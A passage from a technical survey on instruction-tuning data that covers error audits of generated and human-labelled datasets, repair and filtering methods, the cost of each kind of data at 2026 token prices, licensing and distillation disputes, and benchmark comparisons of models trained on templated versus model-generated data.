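Recent audits, mostly of tasks where software can check the answers, have found far fewer errors. *X-Coder* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) used OpenAI's o3-mini to write competitive programming problems and two open reasoning models to solve them. In a human audit of 150 problems, 90% were well defined and 87.3% had a correct solution.

Xie, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *QUEST*, mainly used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to generate tasks that require long web searches. Each task came with a list of requirements and a program to check them. Ten people audited 100 tasks with checkable answers and found faults in at most four. Some of these tasks took more than an hour to inspect. Five people audited 100 tasks that called for a written report and found faults in at most eight.

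These figures depend on the filtering as well as the generator. Xie and colleagues kept only 5,934 of the 17,000 checkable tasks they generated, then trained only on solutions that met every requirement. They examined 50 checking programs at an earlier stage and found that two would not run and six applied the requirements wrongly. Wu and colleagues dropped about 37% of their problems because GPT-5 could not pass any of the tests for them.

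Narrow tasks can have even lower error rates. The generated examples in *FormalRx* (2026) are faulty statements in formal mathematics, labelled by type of error. The paper reports that 196 of 200 sampled labels were correct, and most of the other four confused two similar types.

Translation remains much less reliable in some languages than in others. In *Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs* (2026), native speakers judged only 73.1% of the translations in a test set valid, although all of them had passed automatic checks. The share ranged from 95.9% in Nepali to 46.6% in Tamil.

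Generated advice that depends on current facts can also often contain factual errors. Hosen (2025), in *Fine-Tuning a 7B Advisor on Free-Tier GPUs*, used Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro to generate conversations about studying abroad. Every conversation passed the format checks, but an audit of 40 answers found a factual error in an estimated 28% to 40% of them. The sample is small, with a margin of error of about 15 points either way, and the generator dates from 2023. The result is therefore better evidence that format checks don't catch factual errors than of how often current models make them.

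The error rate was 46% in Self-Instruct and is about 4% to 13% in the filtered programming and search tasks with checkable answers. These rates are not directly comparable, because none of the newer audits covers as broad a mix of everyday requests as Self-Instruct. Part of the improvement also comes from choosing tasks that software can check.

### Errors in human labels

Gold labels can be wrong too. Nahum and colleagues examined four datasets whose labels record whether one text is consistent with another. Four language models, each with four prompts, labelled 160 examples from each dataset. Two of the researchers then judged each example where the models' combined answer differed from the original label.

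| Dataset | Task | Wrong labels in the sample | Lower limit for the full dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAWS | Paraphrases | 6.2% | 3.0% |
| VitaminC | Checking facts | 8.1% | 4.4% |
| MNBM | Judging summaries | 16.9% | 11.6% |
| BEGIN | Judging dialogue | 21.2% | 15.8% |

In one error, the source text described Hillary Clinton as the Democratic nominee for president in 2016, but the statement "She is the nominee in 2016" was labelled inconsistent with it. The real error rates are probably somewhat higher than the table shows, because the researchers assumed a label was right whenever the models agreed with it.

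FLAN's datasets include PAWS and IMDB, a collection of film reviews. *Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models* (2022) gives examples of wrong sentiment labels in IMDB and in a set of Amazon reviews.

Human-written data can contain errors about as often as model-generated data. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026) examined FOLIO, which people wrote, and MALLS, which GPT-4 wrote. Both datasets pair English sentences with formulas in formal logic. About 42.5% of the FOLIO examples and 42% of the MALLS examples contained errors, although the MALLS sample had only 100 examples. Correcting the errors raised the measured accuracy of leading models by 11 to 23 points because many answers that had been marked wrong were right.

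Fully automatic estimates can be much too low. Confident learning trains a model on the labels and flags those where the model confidently predicts a different label. But a model trained on wrong labels may learn to reproduce them. In *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), confident learning estimated that 2% to 6% of the labels in a collection of scanned documents were wrong, while human reviewers found 11.8% wrong or doubtful.

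It is unclear whether anyone has audited FLAN or P3 as a whole. Error rates from a few of their source datasets can't replace such an audit, because the rates vary so much between datasets and exclude any errors that the templates add.

### Right labels in bad examples

A template can turn a correctly labelled row into a bad example. Suppose a template for Yelp reviews asks "Did the customer enjoy the meal?" and one of the reviews is of a dentist. The label "positive" is still correct for the review, but it doesn't answer the question. Checking the original dataset would not reveal this, so an audit of templated data has to sample the finished examples.

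Other examples have no single right answer. The phrase "told in scattered fashion", from the film-review dataset described earlier, is labelled "negative", but a reader might reasonably call it neutral. The dataset offers only two labels, so the row presents one of them as correct even though the answer is unclear. An audit needs a separate category for such cases, or its error rate will depend on how the judge reads them.

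A model can sometimes guess correct labels without doing the task, because the way people wrote or labelled the examples left patterns called annotation artifacts. In natural language inference, for example, a model may learn that one sentence follows from another if the two share most of their words. This rule fails for "The lawyer called the doctor" and "The doctor called the lawyer". Checking examples one at a time won't reveal such a pattern, because every label may be correct.

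This problem remains when a model generates the data. *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?* (2025) found that sentence pairs with overlapping words were more common in generated inference data than in MultiNLI, a human-written dataset that FLAN uses. On ordinary examples, training on the generated data helped almost as much as training on the original data, but it helped less on examples designed to make the shortcut fail.

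### Repairing the data

The most direct fix for wrong examples is to compare each output with a known answer and drop those that don't match. This works for arithmetic and for questions with gold labels, but it doesn't detect bad reasoning that happens to reach the right answer.

Filtering out wrong answers can also remove useful examples. *Hint Tuning* (2026) compared training on 1,000 worked solutions with training on only the 421 that had correct answers. The model scored 50.0% on AIME25, a mathematics competition, after training on the full set, and 43.3% after training on the filtered set. The filter had mostly removed long solutions to hard problems. The evidence is limited, because AIME25 has only 30 problems and the filtered set was less than half the size of the full one. But the gap was larger on another competition (53.3% against 33.3%).

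Filtering also helps little when most answers are already right. *Efficient Response Generation Strategy Selection for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (2025) found that removing or rewriting wrong examples improved results by less than 2%, and attributed this to the accuracy of the commercial models that wrote the data.

Testing a program by running it requires knowing the correct output. Wu and colleagues ran several candidate solutions on each test input and treated the most common output as correct. They then chose the solution that passed the most tests, giving harder tests more weight, and confirmed the choice on tests they had set aside. A 7-billion-parameter model scored 53.4 on a programming benchmark after training on solutions chosen this way, compared with 47.0 after training on unchecked solutions to the same number of problems.

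Voting helps only to the extent that errors are independent. If a model is right 80% of the time, the majority of three answers is right about 90% of the time when its errors are independent, but still only 80% when it makes the same mistake in every attempt. In Wu and colleagues' tests, voting among eight solutions gave the right result 94.7% of the time on an existing set of programming problems. On their own generated problems, it was right 87.3% of the time, according to the human audit. Some of those problems were poorly defined, and models may have misread them in the same way.

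For open requests, researchers often have a model score each example and keep the best. This can catch irrelevant or incoherent answers, but the scoring model may miss errors it would make itself. *When Audit Quality Fails to Predict Downstream Utility* (2026) compared several selection methods on the same pools of generated examples in African languages. The examples that scored best in the automatic audit were not reliably the most useful for training.

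Scoring works better when the model checks small, specific points. Xie and colleagues' checking programs, which break each task into many separate requirements, agreed with people in 108 of 110 cases. In the other two, the program accepted a wrong answer.

Models can also help repair human labels. Nahum and colleagues found that when their models were more than 95% confident that a label was wrong, the models were right over two thirds of the time. The researchers tried either deleting these examples from the training data or switching their labels. Both methods improved performance by up to 4%, and switching worked better at high confidence because it kept more data. Making the same changes to random examples did not produce this gain.

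The last repair is to keep the requests and have a better model rewrite the outputs. For Self-Instruct, this produced the 10% gain described earlier. Wang, Kordi and colleagues measured that gain by having people rate answers to 252 new requests on subjects such as email and programming. By contrast, adding more of the original data brought almost no improvement beyond 16,000 instructions.

Rewriting outputs can't fix a bad request. In the audit, only 79% of examples had a suitable input, so at least a fifth of the data would still have been faulty even with perfect outputs. The 10% gain doesn't measure the effect of correcting errors alone, since the stronger model probably also improved answers that were already acceptable.

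### Why noisy data can still help

GPT-3 improved greatly after training on Self-Instruct data, even though almost half of the examples had a fault. Wang, Kordi and colleagues point out that most of the faulty examples were still partly correct or in the right format, so a model can learn from them how to respond to a request.

The same seems to hold for long reasoning. In *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026) had a small Qwen model write 16 solutions to each of 3,000 mathematics problems. They trained several models on the 22,222 solutions that reached the right answer and, separately, on the 25,778 that did not. Models trained on the wrong solutions reached 97.7% of the accuracy of those trained on the right ones.

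The models did more than memorize the errors. One 4-billion-parameter model solved about 13% of the training problems before tuning and 34.6% after training on wrong solutions to them. The researchers conclude that it mainly learned to work through a problem in steps. A solution with one arithmetic error can still demonstrate those steps well. The wrong solutions also came more often from hard problems, which may have partly made up for their errors.

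*Shape of Thought* (2025) found that model-written reasoning with wrong final answers can be better training data than correct reasoning written by people. It attributes this to the model-written text being closer to what the model being trained would write. Having a model paraphrase the human solutions also improved results, which supports this explanation.

Some errors do more harm. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) added different kinds of error to the training data for three model families. Wrong labels consistently did the most damage, while grammatical and typing errors occasionally helped slightly.

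### Random and systematic errors

Suppose a task has four labels and 40% of the training labels are wrong. If the errors are random, the right label appears 60% of the time and each wrong one about 13%, so a model that learns these proportions will still give the right label the highest probability. If every error is the same wrong label, the proportions are 60% and 40%, and in a small dataset the wrong label can be more common by chance for some inputs. Errors that affect one kind of input are worse. If labellers mark every sarcastic review as positive, the model has no correctly labelled sarcastic reviews to learn from.

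Collecting more data reduces the effect of random errors, which tend to cancel out, but not the effect of systematic ones. *Feeding LLM Annotations to BERT Classifiers at Your Own Risk* (2025) splits a classifier's expected error into two parts. One comes from having a limited number of examples and shrinks as the dataset grows. The other comes from the bias of the model that wrote the labels and stays the same however many labels that model writes.

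Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, tested how label errors affect a small classifier for tasks such as sending a message to the right department. They trained it on 2,818 generated examples, some of which they deliberately mislabelled. With 10% random errors, they detected no loss of accuracy. With 20%, accuracy fell by 3.4 points. It fell by 7.4 points when they instead changed 20% of the labels to the wrong answer that the classifier was already most likely to confuse with the right one.

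Each result comes from a single run. The researchers also used the test set to work out which labels were easily confused, which may exaggerate the gap. *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (2017) found little difference between random and structured errors in image classifiers, as long as the right label remained the most common. The findings may differ because Khan and Misri had far fewer examples of each label.

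Natural errors seem to be at least partly systematic. Khan and Misri had a second model check their test labels, and in about half of its disagreements on multiple-choice questions, it chose the easily confused answer. In an extreme case, many of the untuned GPT-3 outputs in Honovich and colleagues' test failed to stop. In Hosen's study, an audit of the trained model found four factual errors, all of which were already in the generated training answers.

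Systematic errors may also explain why wrong reasoning does great harm in some experiments and almost none in others. In *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*, Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026) used software to insert errors into correct solutions to school mathematics problems. Each training set had one type of error, such as multiplying instead of dividing, always in the first equation or always in the last. In some sets, only the reasoning or only the final answer was wrong.

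As the share of faulty examples rose from zero to 100%, a 1-billion-parameter model went from solving 43.61% of test problems in two attempts, on average, to solving 13.80%. In the worst case, it solved almost none. The wrong solutions in Yu, Liang and colleagues' experiment contained mistakes that a model had made itself, which were presumably more varied. The models also differed in size, so this comparison is only suggestive.

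Misra and colleagues then trained their models by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries problems and receives a reward for correct answers. This brought average accuracy back to about 60% at every level of error, within half a percentage point of models that had started from correct solutions. Reinforcement learning without earlier training on examples reached 35%. Training first on eight three-line examples with wrong sums raised that to 69.3%, apparently because the examples taught the model how to lay out an answer.

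## Working out what each kind of data costs

The cost of an instruction dataset depends on which expenses one counts. A developer may have to pay for labels, template writing, text generation, checking, and computing time to train the student model. Templated data is cheap largely because other people have already paid for the labels. Model-generated data needs no existing labels, but the developer pays for every generated token, including those in wrong examples.

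### What the early projects paid

Wang, Kordi and colleagues paid about $600 to generate the Self-Instruct data, or 0.7 cents per instance. The table compares this with two projects that used stronger generators. The totals for Unnatural Instructions are the researchers' rounded prices multiplied by the number of examples.

| Dataset | Examples | Cost of generation | Cost per example |
|---|---|---|---|
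| Self-Instruct | 82,439 | About $600 | 0.7 cents |
| Alpaca | 52,002 | Under $500 | Under 1 cent |
| Unnatural Instructions, original examples | 68,478 | About $1,400 | 2 cents |
| Unnatural Instructions, with rephrasings | 240,670 | About $2,400 | 1 cent |

Most of the $600 probably bought text that never reached the dataset. OpenAI charged $0.02 per 1,000 tokens at the time, so $600 paid for 30 million tokens, or about 364 per instance. The average instance is only about 71 tokens long. The rest presumably paid for the worked examples in the prompts and for text that the filters rejected.

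Wang, Kordi and colleagues paid OpenAI another $338 to tune GPT-3 on the data, so training made up more than a third of the combined cost. Taori and colleagues tuned a much smaller model in three hours on eight A100 chips for less than $100, which implies a price below about $4.20 per GPU-hour (one hour's use of one chip). For the same number of output tokens, templated data usually takes more computing to train on, because its prompts are longer.

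These figures exclude the time researchers spent designing and testing prompts and filters. Honovich and colleagues estimate that a person could write the fifteen examples for their prompts in about an hour, but building the pipeline must have taken much longer.

### The price of a correct example

Honovich and colleagues compared their cost of 2 cents per generated example with an earlier estimate of $0.50 to $1.00 for human annotation. That estimate leaves out the cost of designing the task and the annotators' software. At the lower human price, a generated example is 25 times cheaper. But only 56.5% of the generated examples they sampled were correct, so each correct one cost about $0.02/0.565$, or 3.5 cents. A correct human example still costs about 14 times as much if all the human examples are correct, and about 16 times as much if 10% are wrong.

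This calculation spreads the cost over the correct examples but leaves the wrong ones in the dataset. A developer who wants to remove them has to check everything. If checking one example costs $k$ dollars, each correct example costs

$$\frac{0.02 + k}{0.565}$$

Generated data costs 21 cents at 10 cents per check. At about 26 cents per check, it costs $0.50, the same as new human annotation. Those 26 cents pay for about a minute of reading by a checker paid $15 an hour, which may be enough for a sentiment label but not for a long answer. If the checker is paid $60 an hour, they pay for only 16 seconds.

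Auditing a sample is much cheaper than checking every example, and the cost doesn't grow with the dataset. But if a $60-an-hour expert spent three minutes on each of 200 examples, the audit would cost $600, as much as generating the whole Self-Instruct dataset. Many developers rely on automatic filters instead. This is partly reasonable because faulty examples can still be useful for training. The price per correct example ignores that usefulness, so it probably makes generated data look somewhat more expensive than it is.

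### When the labels already exist

The comparison with human annotation assumes that someone has to write or label every human example from scratch. Templated data reuses existing labels, so the added cost is mainly writing and reviewing the templates. If each of FLAN's roughly 620 templates took half an hour of work at $60 an hour, the total would be $18,600. That is about 1 cent per example when spread over as many as 1.86 million rows, which is close to Self-Instruct's cost per example.

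The cost of templates is fixed, so the cost per example falls as a task supplies more examples. The table uses the same assumed wage, at which ten templates cost $300. It counts 50 cents for each new human label and 3.5 cents for each correct generated example, and assumes that all human labels are correct.

| Examples of the task | Templates, with existing labels | Templates, with new labels | Model-generated |
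|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $3.00 | $3.50 | $0.035 |
| 1,000 | $0.30 | $0.80 | $0.035 |
| 10,000 | $0.03 | $0.53 | $0.035 |
| 30,000 | $0.01 | $0.51 | $0.035 |

If a task already has labels, templated data becomes cheaper than generated data at about 8,500 examples with ten templates, or about 850 with one. If the task has no labelled dataset, generation is cheaper at every size, because a new label alone costs many times as much as a generated example. These numbers are based on a generator that is equally accurate on every task, which is unlikely, so a task that the generator does badly could still be worth labelling by hand.

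Honovich and colleagues also found that, on the Super-NaturalInstructions test set, generated data gave better results than the collection's own data for the same money, but worse results for the same number of examples. For this comparison they priced each Super-NaturalInstructions example at $0.50, although much of that collection reuses existing labels.

The assumed price of $0.50 per example may be too high or too low. The 64,000 examples in the test came from roughly 660 tasks, so the price amounts to a little under $50 per task, and several rounds of expert review could easily cost more than that. But once a task has a finished instruction, it can supply thousands more examples for almost nothing.

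Those extra examples may add little, however. When Wang, Kordi and colleagues trained GPT-3 on two templated collections, they kept all the instructions but sampled only 50,000 instances from each. Earlier work and their own first experiments had suggested that fewer instances per task did not hurt performance on new tasks.

The cost of each new instruction may therefore matter more than the cost of each example. Self-Instruct's instructions cost about 1.1 cents each, while a template costs $30 under the assumptions above. Many of the generated instructions are probably variations on one another, but even if only one in ten were a new task, each new task would cost about 11 cents.

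### Prices in 2026

Prices per token have fallen sharply, especially for small models. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) reports that in July OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, its cheapest version, by roughly 80%, to $0.20 per million input tokens and $1.20 per million output tokens. It adds that cheap Chinese open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, had put more pressure on American companies to justify their prices. GPT-6 Luna now costs half as much or less.

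The table shows what two jobs would cost at current list prices from OpenAI and from DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing*. The first is regenerating the Self-Instruct data with the same 30 million tokens, assuming a fifth of them are output. The second is generating one example with a 500-token prompt and 2,000 tokens of reasoning and answer.

| Generator | Input / output price per million tokens | Self-Instruct data again | One long example |
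|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2022) | $20 / $20 | $600 | 5 cents |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 / $0.50 | $5 | 0.1 cents |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, off-peak | $0.22 / $0.66 | $9 | 0.1 cents |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, off-peak | $0.66 / $1.98 | $28 | 0.4 cents |
| GPT-6 Sol | $2 / $10 | $108 | 2.1 cents |
| GPT-6 Astra | $10 / $50 | $540 | 10.5 cents |

A small model can now generate as much text as Self-Instruct did for less than 1% of the original price. But developers often want longer answers and stronger generators, which can make each example more expensive even when tokens are cheaper. One long example from GPT-6 Astra costs about 14 times as much as a Self-Instruct instance did.

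At these lower prices, the $300 that ten human-written templates might cost would buy about 285,000 long examples from GPT-6 Luna, more than most labelled datasets contain. A model can also write templates cheaply, as the rephrasings in Unnatural Instructions showed, so people would only need to review them. The main reason to use a labelled dataset is then probably its gold labels, which can serve as answers or as a check on generated ones.

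Developers who run an open-weight model themselves pay for computing time instead of tokens. *HSS-Synth* (Peng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used 2,400 GPU-hours to generate 230,000 instruction-answer pairs in the humanities and social sciences, or about 38 seconds on one GPU per pair. At an assumed $4 per GPU-hour, that would cost $9,600, or 4.2 cents per pair, and at $2 it would cost half as much.

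This is several times the price of a Self-Instruct instance, even though the generator, Qwen3-30B-A3B, is small enough to run on a single chip. The extra cost comes from the number of steps. The model sorts web documents by subject, rates them against twelve criteria, cleans them up and judges the result. It then writes an instruction to fit each document and answers it once as a test. If that answer doesn't match the document closely enough, the software discards the pair. For the pairs that remain, the model writes the dataset's answer with the document in its context.

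The checking seems to have been worth its cost. Comparing the test answer with the document raised the student's average score across eight kinds of ability from 51.3 to 55.2, and writing the final answer from the document raised it to 57.8.

Expert time has become the most expensive part of many projects. If a specialist charges $100 an hour and spends fifteen minutes on an answer, that answer costs $25, about as much as 1,200 long examples from GPT-6 Sol. Checking can cost even more, since some web-search tasks in the QUEST audit took over an hour to inspect. It therefore makes sense to use experts on small samples, or on tasks where models often fail.

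Training costs depend on the model being tuned. In *Building Instruction-Tuning Datasets from Human-Written Instructions with Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2025), Ma, Mizuki and colleagues tuned models of 7 to 13 billion parameters on four or eight H100 chips, in most cases within 24 hours. A run within that time uses at most 192 GPU-hours, which cost $768 at $4 per GPU-hour. New customers can no longer tune a model through OpenAI as the Self-Instruct team did, because the company is winding down that service.

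### Licences and terms of use

Templated data is subject to the licence of every dataset in the mixture. A company that combines sixty datasets has to check the terms of each, and a single research-only dataset can keep the mixture out of a commercial product until the company removes that dataset. The estimates above leave out this legal work.

With model-generated data, the main restriction usually comes from the company that runs the generator. Alpaca cost less than $600 to make, but there were two obstacles to selling it. OpenAI, whose model generated the data, banned developing competing models, and Meta had licensed LLaMA, the model trained on the data, only for non-commercial use. Replacing the data would have removed only OpenAI's restriction.

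Using an open-weight model with a suitable licence to generate data avoids the provider's terms. Ma and colleagues started from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a million real conversations with chatbots, released under a licence that allows commercial use. They kept the human requests but discarded the answers, some of which came from proprietary models. They had two open-weight models, Llama 3.1 405B and Gemma 2 27B, answer about 454,000 of the requests, and released the results under permissive licences.

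Training on the new Llama answers also gave better results. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 6.82 out of 10 on MT-Bench after training on them, and 4.15 after training on the best of the original answers. The original answers dated from mid-2023, so much of the gain probably reflects a year of progress in language models. The developer still has to read the open model's licence, since it may carry restrictions like LLaMA's.

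### Disputes over distillation in 2026

In 2026, several American companies accused Chinese competitors of breaking such terms on a large scale. In February, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting over 16 million exchanges with its model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). Ofonagoro (2026) reports in *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* that the company made a similar accusation in June against operators linked to Alibaba.

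Anthropic calls distillation a legitimate method and notes that AI companies routinely distil their own models into smaller ones. It objects that competitors broke its terms and regional restrictions, and could acquire abilities for a fraction of the cost of developing them. It also argues that models made this way are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards.

The data itself would be cheap by the standards of AI development. If all 16 million exchanges were as long as the long example above, they would cost about $336,000 at GPT-6 Sol's prices. This is only a rough estimate, because Claude's prices and the real lengths may differ.

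Chinese commentators reject the accusations. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) quotes Tian Feng, former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who calls distillation a widely used technique and says the allegations are meant to hold back China's progress. The Chinese embassy in Washington has also denied the American accusations, according to TechRadar.

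The US government has sided with the American companies. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reports that in September three security agencies named six Chinese firms and said they had extracted billions of tokens from American models since 2024. A November report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that much of Chinese models' apparent progress depends on abilities extracted from American ones, and recommended penalizing illicit extraction.

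New legal penalties have come more slowly. In October, CTB with Zhou Zhou (2026) wrote in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that the government had no comprehensive policy on distillation and had not put the accused companies on the Entity List, which restricts exports to foreign firms. In mid-November, Hansen (2026) was still urging Congress in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* to pass the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, a bill against distillation.

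Companies have made extraction harder by technical means. Anthropic now prevents users from altering a conversation's history, which is a way to get at the model's reasoning, according to CTB with Zhou Zhou. Avoiding distillation can also slow progress, which ByteDance's founder reportedly accepted when barring researchers from distilling rival models (Stan, 2026, *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*).

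The disputes may also make some open-weight generators a less certain way to avoid providers' terms. Peng and colleagues generated HSS-Synth with a model from Alibaba, one of the companies accused. It is unclear whether developers who train on such a model's output could face legal claims themselves.

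## Training on each kind of data and comparing the scores

Researchers train the same pretrained model on different datasets and compare the results, because a dataset's price and error rate don't show how good a model it will produce. Models trained on templated data have tended to do better on tests with short, fixed answers, while those trained on model-generated data have done better on open-ended requests, at least when a strong model wrote the training answers. Many of the tests favoured one kind of data from the start, so it is harder to tell how much of the difference comes from the data itself.

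### What a fair test holds fixed

A fair comparison changes only the training data and keeps the base model, number of examples, training settings, prompt format and tests the same.

Datasets have to be compared on the same base model because models differ in how much they have left to learn. *OpenDataArena* (2025), a project at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, compares more than 120 instruction datasets. It trained two models on the same large collection of maths and programming solutions. Average maths scores rose by 58.5 points for Llama 3.1 8B and by 37.7 points for Qwen2.5 7B, although Qwen still scored slightly higher after training.

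Training settings can matter more than the kind of data. Tk-Instruct, a T5 model trained on Super-NaturalInstructions, scored 45.6 on that collection's test tasks. Honovich and colleagues trained a similar T5 model on the same collection with different settings, and it scored 54.0. They also used a different sample of the data and a slightly different version of T5, so the settings may not explain the whole gain. But the gain is four times the gap they found between templated and generated data on the same tasks.

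The test prompt can also determine whether a dataset appears to help or hurt a model. Wang, Ivison and colleagues trained LLaMA 7B on Super-NaturalInstructions and tested it on BIG-Bench Hard. It scored 37.4 when prompted to answer immediately and 3.3 when prompted to reason first. The untuned model scored about 33 with either prompt.

Dataset size is the hardest thing to match, because examples differ so much in length. Wang, Ivison and colleagues used 100,000 examples from Flan V2 and 52,002 from GPT4-Alpaca, which pairs Alpaca's instructions with new answers from GPT-4. GPT4-Alpaca has about half as many examples but more than twice as many output tokens (8.4 million against 3.1 million). A comparison can equalize the number of examples, the number of output tokens or the cost, but usually not all three.

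### GPT-3 with templated data and with its own

Wang, Kordi and colleagues trained GPT-3 on the Self-Instruct data and on samples of two templated collections. They tested each version on the 119 held-out tasks from Super-NaturalInstructions, with 100 examples per task and no solved examples in the prompt, and scored the outputs with ROUGE-L.

| Training data for GPT-3 | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 6.8 |
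| T0's data | 37.9 |
| Self-Instruct | 39.9 |
| Super-NaturalInstructions | 49.5 |
| Super-NaturalInstructions and Self-Instruct | 51.6 |

GPT-3 scored slightly higher after training on data it had generated itself than after training on T0's data, which had taken far more human work. Training on its own data also brought it close to the 40.8 scored by an early InstructGPT model, which OpenAI had trained on human-written answers. Training on Super-NaturalInstructions gave a much higher score than either of those datasets, but the test tasks come from the same collection. Wang, Kordi and colleagues attribute its lead to the similar style and format of the training and test instructions.

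Adding the Self-Instruct data to Super-NaturalInstructions raised the score by another 2.1 points. This suggests that the generated data contained something the templated data lacked, although the combined set was presumably also larger.

The ranking changed on the team's 252 everyday requests. The people who wrote the requests graded each answer A (valid and satisfying), B (acceptable with minor flaws), C (relevant but with serious errors) or D (irrelevant or invalid). GPT-3 trained on Self-Instruct data beat the versions trained on either templated collection by a large margin. When A and B both counted as success, it was only 5 percentage points behind the early InstructGPT model.

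The set of requests is probably a better test of usefulness than the 119 tasks, because those tasks come from research datasets. But it may favour Self-Instruct somewhat, because members of the team that made the data also wrote the requests and graded the answers.

### The same number of examples of each kind

Honovich and colleagues made a more tightly controlled comparison by training one 11-billion-parameter T5 model on 64,000 examples from Super-NaturalInstructions and another on 64,000 from Unnatural Instructions, with everything else the same. The last column of the table shows the results with the model-written rephrasings added, which bring the generated set to 240,670 examples.

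| Test | Untuned | Templated | Generated | Generated, with rephrasings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Super-NaturalInstructions | 24.3 | 54.0 | 51.9 | 49.3 |
| T0's held-out tasks | 40.2 | 44.0 | 45.7 | 49.0 |
| BIG-Bench Hard, original wording | 0.0 | 10.2 | 16.0 | 28.1 |
| BIG-Bench Hard, as questions | 0.7 | 29.7 | 29.5 | 29.4 |
| LMentry | 20.6 | 34.6 | 42.0 | 50.7 |

Training on the templated data gave clearly higher scores only on that data's own benchmark. Training on the generated data gave higher scores on LMentry, a test of basic language abilities, and on BIG-Bench Hard in its original wording. When BIG-Bench Hard's tasks were reworded as questions with instructions, the scores were almost equal. Much of the generated data's lead on that benchmark therefore seems to come from making models better at handling unfamiliar wording.

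Templated data can make up for this with quantity. FLAN-T5, which Google trained on over 14 million mostly templated examples, scored 52.2 on LMentry and about 40 on both versions of BIG-Bench Hard. Its data also included solved examples and step-by-step reasoning, so its lead doesn't come from quantity alone. But a developer who already has the labels can easily produce millions of templated examples, and a test that uses equal numbers of examples doesn't measure that advantage.

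### Twelve datasets and two mixtures

Wang, Ivison and colleagues made the broadest early comparison. They put twelve datasets into one chat format and trained LLaMA 13B on each for two epochs, or passes through the data. They also made two mixtures by simply joining datasets. The human mixture has Flan V2, the chain-of-thought data, Dolly and OpenAssistant. The second adds GPT4-Alpaca, Code-Alpaca and ShareGPT to these.

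In the table, "Maths" is a test of school word problems, "Languages" has questions in 11 languages, and "Code" is the share of programming problems solved within ten attempts. The win rate is against text-davinci-003, with GPT-4 as the judge. The average covers the five tests before it and leaves out the win rate.

| Training data | Kind | MMLU | Maths | BIG-Bench Hard | Languages | Code | Average | Win rate |
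|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 42.3 | 14.5 | 39.3 | 43.2 | 28.6 | 33.6 | |
| Super-NaturalInstructions | Templated | 49.7 | 4.0 | 4.5 | 50.2 | 12.9 | 24.3 | 4.2 |
| Flan V2 | Templated | 50.6 | 20.0 | 40.8 | 47.2 | 16.8 | 35.1 | 3.2 |
| Chain of thought | Templated, with human reasoning | 44.2 | 40.0 | 41.9 | 47.8 | 23.7 | 39.5 | 6.0 |
| Dolly | Human-written | 45.6 | 18.0 | 28.4 | 46.5 | 31.0 | 33.9 | 13.7 |
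| OpenAssistant | Human-written | 43.3 | 15.0 | 39.6 | 33.4 | 31.9 | 32.6 | 58.1 |
| Self-Instruct | Generated | 30.4 | 11.0 | 30.7 | 41.3 | 12.5 | 25.2 | 5.0 |
| Unnatural Instructions | Generated | 46.4 | 8.0 | 33.7 | 40.9 | 23.9 | 30.6 | 8.4 |
| Alpaca | Generated | 45.0 | 9.5 | 36.6 | 31.1 | 29.9 | 30.4 | 21.9 |
| Code-Alpaca | Generated | 42.5 | 13.5 | 35.6 | 38.9 | 34.2 | 32.9 | 15.8 |
| GPT4-Alpaca | Generated | 46.9 | 16.5 | 38.8 | 23.5 | 36.6 | 32.5 | 63.1 |
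| Baize | Generated | 43.7 | 10.0 | 38.7 | 33.6 | 28.7 | 30.9 | 21.9 |
| ShareGPT | Human requests, model answers | 49.3 | 27.0 | 40.4 | 30.5 | 34.1 | 36.3 | 70.5 |
| Human mixture | | 50.2 | 38.5 | 39.6 | 47.0 | 25.0 | 40.1 | 35.0 |
| Human and GPT mixture | | 49.3 | 40.5 | 43.3 | 45.6 | 35.9 | 42.9 | 56.5 |

Flan V2 produced the highest MMLU score and the lowest win rate. GPT4-Alpaca scored 3.7 points lower on MMLU but had a win rate of 63.1%. Which dataset has the higher average depends on whether the win rate is included. Wang, Ivison and colleagues included it, and GPT4-Alpaca led Flan V2 by 37.6 to 29.8. Without it, Flan V2 leads by 35.1 to 32.5, and GPT4-Alpaca falls slightly below the untuned model.

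Alpaca and GPT4-Alpaca have the same instructions, so any difference between them comes from the answers. Replacing text-davinci-003's answers with GPT-4's raised the win rate from 21.9% to 63.1%, but the MMLU score by only 1.9 points.

Training on the Self-Instruct data lowered all five of LLaMA's benchmark scores, although similar training had greatly improved GPT-3. Wang, Ivison and colleagues suspect that poor data quality caused the drop, since an untuned model wrote the data. The tests also differed. Untuned GPT-3 had received instructions without examples and mostly failed to respond properly, so it had much room to improve. Most of the LLaMA tests included solved examples, which showed even the untuned model what to do.

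The larger mixture, which adds three GPT datasets to the human mixture, had the best average but came first in only two of the six tests, maths and BIG-Bench Hard. Adding the GPT datasets raised the code score from 25.0 to 35.9 and the win rate from 35.0% to 56.5%, while the scores for MMLU and languages each fell by about a point. The larger mixture has roughly 490,000 examples and the human mixture roughly 250,000, so this comparison doesn't separate the effect of mixing from the effect of having more data. The maths test used only 200 problems, so gaps of a few points there could be chance.

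### Tests that resemble the training data

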